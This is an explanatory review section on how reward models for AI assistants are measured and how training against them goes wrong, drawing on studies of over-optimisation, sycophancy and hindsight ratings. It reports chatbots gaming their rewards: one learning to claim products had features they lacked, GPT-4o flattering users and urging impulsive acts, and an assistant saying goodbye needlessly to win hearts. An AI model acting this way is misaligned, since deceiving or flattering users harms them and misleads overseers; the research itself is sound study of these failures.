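Most people want answers to be helpful and harmless, but they also want different things from the same kind of answer. *RMGAP* tests whether a reward model can adapt when a request makes such a preference clear. For each of its 1,097 cases, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technical detail, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four versions of the request, each designed to make a different answer the best choice. In one version of a request about armed robbery, the user asks for a precise legal definition of the term, and in another, for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

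A reward model that always scores the formal answer above the casual one is right only when the request calls for the formal answer, so its accuracy on that pair is exactly 50%. By the same reasoning, a model whose scores don't depend on the request picks the best of the four answers exactly 25% of the time.

The best of 24 reward models chose the intended answer in 70.0% of pairs. The highest score for choosing it from four answers was 49.3%, from a different model. Both scores are well above what a model that ignored the request would get, so reward models do adjust their standard to what people ask for, though even the best ones often chose wrongly. The model with the best overall accuracy got only 66% of pairs right on the mathematics and coding requests, where it couldn't use errors to choose between the answers because the benchmark's designers had checked that they were correct.

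Rewording a request often changed how the models ranked the answers, even when its meaning stayed the same. Each request had three versions expressing the same preference, and the model with the best pairwise accuracy put the four answers in the same order for all three only 58% of the time. A large language model that ranked all four answers at once was almost as accurate on pairs, at 69.8%, but kept the same order only 16% of the time.

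Language models wrote both the answers and the requests, including the preferences stated in them, so these preferences were not collected from users. *RMGAP* inspected a fifth of the cases by hand. The benchmark is therefore closer to a test of following instructions about style than of predicting what a particular person would like. Users often leave such preferences unstated, and a reward model fitted to one person's ratings would have to infer them.

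Another approach is to give the reward model the standard for judging answers separately from the request. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote criteria in their own words and judged pairs of answers by them. After discarding unclear criteria and conflicting judgements, the researchers had 3,725 labelled pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing model tested, chose the right label 66.5% of the time when a tie was also a possible label.

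Jin and colleagues also trained their own reward models, using 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. GPT-4o wrote each criterion by looking at a pair of answers and describing a preference that would favour one of them, so the criterion, and not just general quality, determined which answer was correct. Their Bradley-Terry model scored 73.7% on the benchmark without ties and 65.4% with them. They report that training on written criteria was crucial for getting the model to change its scores when the criterion changed.

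In principle, a developer could give such a model the criterion "prefer the answer that will do this person more good over the next year". The model might apply it sensibly, using what it learned from pretraining and from other criteria. But a high score on *Omni-Reward*'s benchmark wouldn't show that the model had done so, because the students' labels record only which answer fits a criterion and include no data on how the answers later affected people.

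### From ratings to measured benefit

None of these studies trains a reward model on task ratings and then compares its scores with measured benefit to people. A direct test would record how well people did after receiving different answers, and check whether the reward model gave higher scores to the answers that helped them more.

Frick and colleagues come closest, because people used the assistants they trained with reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of the nine reward models in the table above scored all the answers. For each reward model, they trained a copy of the assistant with direct preference optimisation, using the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and a random answer as the rejected one. They put the nine assistants on Chatbot Arena without revealing which was which, and collected 12,190 votes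 in six days.

Five of the nine assistants were rated higher than the original Llama model. The other four were rated slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. The best, trained with Athene-RM-70B, would be expected to win about 55% of votes against the original. Training on a reward model's scores could make an assistant more popular, but some well-regarded reward models produced no detectable gain.

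A reward model's accuracy on earlier votes predicted the assistants' popularity better than its accuracy on correctness did. The best measures on PPE correlated with popularity at about 0.77, though with only nine assistants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with popularity. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, accuracy on earlier votes predicted popularity slightly less well than before, while accuracy on correctness predicted it equally well.

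It also mattered whether a reward model could judge individual answers. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models in PPE in nearly the same order as visitors had, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it agreed with only 57% of individual votes, and the assistant trained with it was no more popular than the original. The training required it to pick the better of two answers from the same assistant, and being able to rank assistants by their general popularity wasn't enough for that.

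Malik and colleagues also evaluated assistants trained with reward models, but they measured the assistants' average score on nine standard tests. Together, the two experiments cover popularity and ability. An assistant could improve on both and still leave its users worse off. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, the ordinary chatbot helped students with practice problems but lowered their exam results.

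Researchers could begin a direct test by using existing reward models to score the ordinary chatbot's full solutions and the tutor version's hints from that experiment. The exam results already show which version served students better, so higher scores for the full solutions would conflict with the measured benefit. A larger study could randomly assign people to receive answers that a reward model scored higher or lower, then compare how they were doing some weeks later.

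## What happens when an assistant is trained to score highly?

Benchmarks test a reward model on existing answers. During training, the assistant writes new answers and shifts towards whatever scores well. This tends to favour answers that the reward model overrates over ones it underrates. Training also makes the answers less like those that raters compared, so fewer of the reward model's ratings are relevant to them. A reward model can therefore be accurate on ordinary answers and still train a worse assistant.

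### The best of 16 answers

The simplest way to pursue a high score is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. Suppose that the score $S$ and the person's overall good $G$ are jointly normal with correlation ρ, as in the earlier estimate of how accurate a perfect judge of the task could be. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

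$$E[G \mid S = s] = \rho s$$

The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the score and the person's good is ρ = 0.5, choosing the top-scoring of 16 answers therefore raises the person's good by 0.88 standard deviations on average. Choosing with perfect knowledge of the person's good would raise it by 1.77. The top-scoring answer would still be worse than average for the person about one time in six. With 1,000 answers, the average gain is 3.24 standard deviations in the score and 1.62 in the person's good.

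Imperfect correlation between the score and true quality alone makes the gain from selecting for high scores smaller, but does no harm on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a similar result for a score that equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. True quality keeps rising with the score no matter how strong the selection is, but more slowly than the score does.

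Some requests can still lead to harm. In the earlier example, ρ was 0.8 for 95% of requests and −0.5 for the rest, such as questions about whether the user was in the right. Best-of-16 sampling would raise the person's good by 1.41 on the first group and lower it by 0.88 on the second. The average gain would be 1.30, so a developer who tracked only the average would see a clear improvement.

### Rare but very large errors

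Large scoring errors may be more common than a bell curve would predict. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an odd string of text that adds 100 points to its score without helping the reader, while the scores of ordinary answers differ by about 1 point. An assistant that learns to write the string in 1% of its answers raises its average score by about 1 point without becoming more useful.

For the usual penalty on drifting from the starting policy, developers measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

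$$\text{KL} = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting one, and the divergence is zero if they are the same. Writing the string in 1% of answers raises the divergence by only about 0.04. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, raising the average score by 1 point through better answers raises it by at least 0.5. The useless change adds less than a tenth as much divergence, so the penalty does little to discourage it.

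*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while staying extremely close to the starting policy and being no more useful than it. Errors are heavy-tailed when their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy makes the best policy more and more useful.

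The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The best sequence they found scored about 1.9 points above average. Because the starting policy was very unlikely to write it, using it in 1% of answers would produce a divergence of 13 from that policy, while raising the average score by only 0.02.

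This is reassuring about outlier scores in those two models. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of quality, so the encouraging half of their theory may not apply.

### Features that raise the score and lower the benefit

Training can also do harm without extreme errors. Suppose an answer's score is its usefulness plus its flattery, and its benefit to the user is its usefulness minus its flattery. Suppose also that, among ordinary answers, usefulness and flattery are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.3. The score then correlates with the benefit at 0.83, and the reward model scores the more beneficial of two answers higher 81% of the time.

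Now a developer trains a policy on this score. Usefulness rises by 2 points and then stops, because the policy has reached the limit of its ability. Flattery is easier to add and rises by 3. The benefit rises at first, while usefulness is rising faster than flattery, but it ends 1 point lower even though the score is 5 points higher. The accuracy of 81% did not indicate that the benefit would fall, because flattery varied so little in the answers used to measure accuracy. The experiments on sycophancy described earlier suggest that flattery can work this way in practice, at least when people ask about their own conduct.

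### Why low test error isn't enough

Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and gets 399 of every 400 exactly right. The remaining answer is worthless but gets a 1, and no other answer scores as high. This model picks the better answer in 99.5% of random pairs. If a developer uses it to choose the best of several answers, it picks a worthless one 4% of the time when there are 16 answers and 92% of the time when there are 1,000.

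Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem in general. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the starting policy's answers, measured as the root of the mean squared error. They bound how far best-of-N sampling can fall short of a good policy, using two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because more samples give a better chance of finding a good answer. The second is

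$$\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

and it grows, because more samples also give a better chance of finding an overrated answer. In the example, ε is 0.05, so at N = 400 this term equals 1, the whole length of the scale. The researchers prove that losses of about this size do occur in some cases.

Every method of choosing answers has a proven limit. A small average error in the reward model guarantees less when the starting policy seldom writes the answers a good policy would write. The test then consists mostly of other answers, so it is a weak check of whether the reward model can recognise the good ones.

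In an experiment on grade-school maths problems, the chosen answers became more accurate at first and then less accurate as N increased, while their scores kept rising. Huang and colleagues propose limiting how far a high score can raise the probability of a rare answer. With this method, accuracy stayed roughly level instead of falling, though developers need to tune one of its settings. The method protects against overrated rare answers but doesn't correct raters' mistakes about common ones.

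High accuracy doesn't guarantee that training will have much effect. A reward model might score terrible answers far below decent ones, and rank the decent ones correctly but with almost equal scores. A policy that already writes decent answers will learn very slowly from it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training time grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores given to the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one that separates the policy's answers more clearly.

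Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can work well for training one assistant but barely change another. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results from some top-scoring reward models built on language models unrelated to the assistant.

### Curves that rise and then fall

The standard measurements of over-optimisation date from 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

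The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall earlier and more steeply. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the formula predicts that the score returns to its starting value. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

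Larger proxy reward models and more labels led to higher gold scores. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that learned to favour longer answers may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because it only slows the gain.

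They suggest that collecting fresh ratings during training should help. If a developer splits the same total distance into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, their formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$, assuming α and β stay the same in every round.

Later work extended these results to methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

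Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of rating data mattered. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, they prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit, and only more comparisons can.

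Tests of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, growth with $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well. Under either rule, each further gain of the same size needs many times more comparisons.

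In these experiments, the labels defined what counted as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real labels can also differ from what people intend. Their set-up leaves out this further source of over-optimisation, but it may matter more for a person's overall good than the gap they measured.

A common check also misses mistakes that raters share. Bai and colleagues split their human ratings in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only the first model to train the policy. According to Lambert, improvements on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This check can detect mistakes that only one reward model makes, but both models would inherit any mistake common among the raters.

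### Training on users' reactions

The closest evidence from real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict from the conversation whether a user would give a Meta AI chatbot message a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but 10% of the messages in the million training examples had one.

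Each label concerned a single message, so the reward model's training data contained no comparisons between answers to the same prompt. To test whether this mattered, the researchers split the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data and trained on single answers labelled good or bad. Accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only 3%.

In conversations from after the training period, the Love model scored a message that a user had given a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. It may do this partly by recognising the kind of conversation, since users give more hearts when they are bonding with the chatbot or asking for recommendations.

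In a second test, Han and colleagues scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in Love reactions when Meta tried it on users. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99. Meta had not trained any of these versions directly on Love reactions, so the result shows how well the score predicted users' behaviour before anyone optimised for it.

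The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant. All used the same weights for separate helpfulness and safety scores, and only the weight on the Love score differed. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
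| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness fell from 1.53 to 1.28, but only the direction of that change is meaningful. The paper calls it a 16% loss, but a percentage depends on where zero is, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

The version with the most weight on Love reactions sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still there. It did this because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. Both Love-trained versions were more cheerful than the original and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

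Real Love reactions kept rising with the Love score, so this was not over-optimisation of the score in Gao and colleagues' sense. The losses were in qualities that Love reactions don't measure. The Love model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues advise against using it without separate checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety. They suggest rewarding Love only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, which might prevent the needless goodbyes.

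They didn't measure whether the new versions were better for people. A user whose share of Love reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But the research on loneliness suggests that coming back to an assistant is weak evidence of benefiting from it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had started flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

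The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can change which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.6 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.04 points higher overall. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by the same margin, and training will then keep pushing the policy towards flattery.

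The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on prepared prompts, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users rate flattery highly, it will look like an improvement in such a trial.

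In its first statement, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The company later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models before release.

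These changes make OpenAI more likely to notice sycophancy, which it now knows to look for. They would help less with harms that neither users nor testers can see in a conversation, such as a student learning less.

### How far a reward's effects can spread

In 2026, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures to a reward signal. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The reward, used to train a "Nerdy" personality, accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

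OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not remove the habit it created. A growing tendency to agree with users would be much harder to spot than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

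The same kind of spread might be useful if developers reward the right things. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it trained a model mostly on standard data, with a small share that rewarded beneficial traits, and that alignment improved beyond the situations in that data. The company presents the traits as a starting point for research and says society should decide which values AI systems ultimately have. The reported gains are in the model's behaviour, so they don't yet show that people are better off after talking to it.

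## Can a reward model be trained on what is good for a person?

If task ratings and immediate preferences leave out part of what is good for people, a developer can try to collect labels that include it. Researchers have shown raters the consequences of an answer, asked users for a second rating days later, had AI systems judge answers by a written principle, and fitted reward models to individuals. Recommender systems, which pick the posts and videos in social media feeds, have also been trained on user satisfaction surveys since at least 2019.

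### Rating an answer after seeing what came of it

Someone who rates advice as soon as they hear it has to predict how things will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. A shop assistant who exaggerates what a television can do makes the customer expect to be happy with it, and earns a good rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that AI systems trained on immediate ratings learn to do the same. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

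$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b}[U(s, a)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s, a)]$$

Here $a$ is what the person does after the conversation, $s$ is the state of the world, and $U$ is how well things then go for them. The foresight value uses the person's own beliefs, $b$. The hindsight value uses the predictions, $P$, of a separate model that doesn't see what the assistant said. Suppose a customer leaves the chat 95% sure that a television has 8K resolution, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the television lacks 8K, the foresight value of buying it is still 0.9, but the true value is −1.

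Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has a model simulate what happens after the conversation and shows this to the rater before asking for a rating. The main test was a simulated online shop, where a chatbot advises a customer choosing between three products of the same kind, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see the features, so the customer has to ask about them. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the lowest price.

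Because the researchers set up the shop, they could calculate how well each customer did, which they call true utility. It is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If a customer needs 8K and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the other scores 0.77.

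The 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 played the customer. After talking to two shops' chatbots, it picked the service it preferred, and this produced 10,000 comparisons for training. For the immediate labels, it chose straight after the conversations. For the "partial hindsight" labels, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on each set of labels, using either a reward model and reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation. The table shows the results, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

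| Training method | Labels | Customer satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate labels, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. A purchase can score no lower than −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, which was worse for them than buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Under hindsight labels, satisfaction and utility rose together, although utility reached only 0.18 out of a maximum of 1. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated restaurant recommendations and course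 advice.

Utility fell because the labels measured satisfaction rather than utility. Errors in the reward model don't explain the fall, because satisfaction did rise, and the same thing happened without a separate reward model.

The researchers then gave two trained chatbots to 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate labels 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight labels 3.69. Once buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the first chatbot and was 3.71 for the second. True utility was −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% and 23%. People's immediate ratings did not reflect the large difference in how well the chatbots had served them. However, the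 participants weren't spending their own money, and the researchers had told them what they needed.

Training on the shop task also changed the model's behaviour on other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate labels. The share of requests for private email addresses that the model refused rose from 62% to 71% after hindsight training and fell to 58% after training on immediate labels. Differences in sycophancy were small but in the same direction. These gains in honesty and discretion may help people, but the tests didn't measure whether they did.

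### What the simulation leaves out

People tested the finished chatbots, but the simulated customer supplied all the training labels. To check its judgements, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios the true agreement rate could still be about 70%. A customer with one stated requirement is also much easier to simulate than a person with a family quarrel.

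The method also assumes that the simulated outcomes are realistic. Liang and colleagues point out that mistakes in the simulation don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading people. Even when the small chatbot's own language model simulated the outcomes, training produced a positive utility of 0.12. But a simulator can be wrong about which actions turn out well. If it always predicted that an apology would be accepted, training would favour advising people to apologise. In the shop, the simulator only had to look up whether a product had a feature, but for advice about a quarrel it would have to predict how another person would react.

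Hindsight is also limited to what the rater sees. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain.

Waiting longer before asking for the rating helps with effects that take time. If benefits at each step vary within a range of $R$, and each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, then a comparison made after $N$ steps of hindsight can miss at most

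$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, this is 9 if the rating is given immediately, 1.1 if it is given after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. If a person's distant future matters nearly as much as their next week, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the guarantee is weak.

### Asking real users again

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected hindsight ratings from people in their everyday lives. Their browser extension, BITE, detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics, such as travel, shopping and homework, and asks the user to rate the answer. If the user later opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the original exchange and asks for the ratings again.

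Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another raised their ratings for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers for a school project.

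The average drop in trust was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. It was the only change that was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after correcting for the five qualities tested. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were also downward, but that result wasn't significant, probably because a few people made most of them. Repeated surveys may also have changed people's judgements, since one participant said the surveys had made them more critical. An email about a trip doesn't show that the person followed the assistant's advice.

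Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but a developer could. Each person rated only one answer, but Meta's experiments with heart reactions suggest that reward models learn almost as well from single labelled answers as from pairs. Getting enough ratings is a bigger problem, because at this study's rate, collecting 10,000 double ratings would take about 1,100 people two weeks.

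### Judging by a written principle

An AI system can produce labels much faster than people can. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a language model reads a question, two answers and a written principle, and estimates how likely each answer is to be better by that principle. These probabilities become the labels for a reward model. In theory, the developer can write down the standard they care about instead of hoping that raters apply it.

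In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how detailed the principles have to be. For one reward model, they wrote four principles against each of five kinds of statement, such as an AI saying it wants power or self-preservation. For another, they used only general guidance amounting to "do what's best for humanity".

The general reward model was slightly worse than the specific one at giving low scores to the five kinds of statement. It was better at recognising ordinary harmful answers than a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found an assistant trained with the general reward model almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with more explicit principles about harm. Only the largest language models could generalise from such a short instruction. Specific principles gave finer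 control over particular harms.

So a reward model can apply a broad standard sensibly to unlisted cases. The experiment doesn't show that "do what's best for this user" would work equally well, because what is best for humanity may not be best for the person asking, and the tests measured harmful statements rather than benefit. The judge also had only the text of the answers. Changing the principle changes what it assesses, as when Kumar and colleagues asked raters to think about the long run, but adds no information about how people fared.

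Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important questions about values to an AI model whose workings nobody can easily inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the model draws its interpretation of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others, and that this bias can be hard to notice before release. Two judges built on different language models could also interpret the same principle differently, since reward models inherit some of their values from pretraining.

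Later researchers have kept using the short version, and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests rules for robots, includes it as a baseline.

### Reward models for individuals

What is good for one person may be bad for another who sends the same request. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. An assistant that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of its users every time. Their reward model gives each person $h$ their own weights on a shared set of features:

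$$r_h(x, y) = \sum_i w_{h,i}\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

Here the weights depend on the person, whereas in ArmoRM, described earlier, they depend on the request. The model also learns the features $\phi_i$ from many people's choices instead of using qualities that researchers chose in advance. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes just a few comparisons.

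To learn features that suit people outside the training data, a developer needs many raters. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far performance in training can differ from performance on new people. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons, its main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where $W$ is how much the model's loss varies within one person's ratings and $B$ is how much its average loss varies between people. Asking the same raters for more comparisons reduces only the first part. Suppose $W$ is 0.2, $B$ is 0.05 and the developer can afford 1,000 comparisons. Collecting 100 from each of ten people gives 0.072, while collecting one from each of 1,000 people gives 0.016. This suits follow-up surveys, which most people won't answer often. In experiments with language models, Barreto and colleagues found that their method helped more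 when there were more raters and they disagreed more.

The largest test with the people whose ratings shaped the models found a much smaller benefit. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 participants from PRISM, the project that collected ratings in 2023. Each participant talked to four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which. The first was the original, and the second was the original with a description of the participant added to its instructions. The researchers trained the third on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the fourth on the same ratings with a small set of learned numbers for each person. They trained both with direct preference optimisation, so the reward was implicit.

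On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original and the personalised version 5.8 points above it. The pooled version, trained on other people's ratings as well as the participant's own, therefore achieved about three quarters of the personalised version's gain. When participants ranked the versions after a full conversation, the personalised and pooled versions did not differ significantly. The version with added instructions did worse than the original, mostly because its answers were shorter.

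Personalisation might help more with other data. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants may have raised the same topics as two years before, which would mean the pooled version already suited them. When they adjusted for length, the personalised version kept more of its advantage than the pooled version did.

Training on preferences also made the assistant more sycophantic and more friend-like, each by about half a point on a ten-point scale scored by another language model. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations that showed more of either trait. Among conversations of equal length, one extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher. The trained versions' advantage was just as large in conversations about emotional well-being, which the 2023 data had not covered. A personalised reward model can learn whose preferences to follow, but if it is trained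 on immediate ratings, it will also learn that person's liking for flattery.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's description of their values and preferences. It ranked the four versions in nearly the right order overall. But when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it was right 32% of the time and was six times as likely to favour the version listed first as the one listed last. It also flattered the assistant far more than real users did. Better simulators exist, but these results suggest that the approach in *RLHS* would be hard to extend from shopping to personal advice, where the label depends on what a particular person cares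 about.

### What recommender systems learned from surveys

Social media companies have faced a version of this problem for years. Their systems mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and watch time, and people often engage with posts they later say they didn't like. Many platforms therefore ask a small sample of users about single posts or videos. Facebook, for instance, has asked "Is this post worth your time?" These platforms train models to predict the answers and use the predictions in ranking, much as an AI developer uses a reward model.

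In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) gathered evidence from seven platforms, five of which used such surveys. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's answers. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a model with that correlation would put two items in the right order 56% of the time. Such a model can still help a feed, because a feed chooses from many items. Picking the item with the highest predicted score out of 16 would raise satisfaction by about a third of a standard deviation. Some of the prediction error comes from chance in how people answer, which no model could predict.

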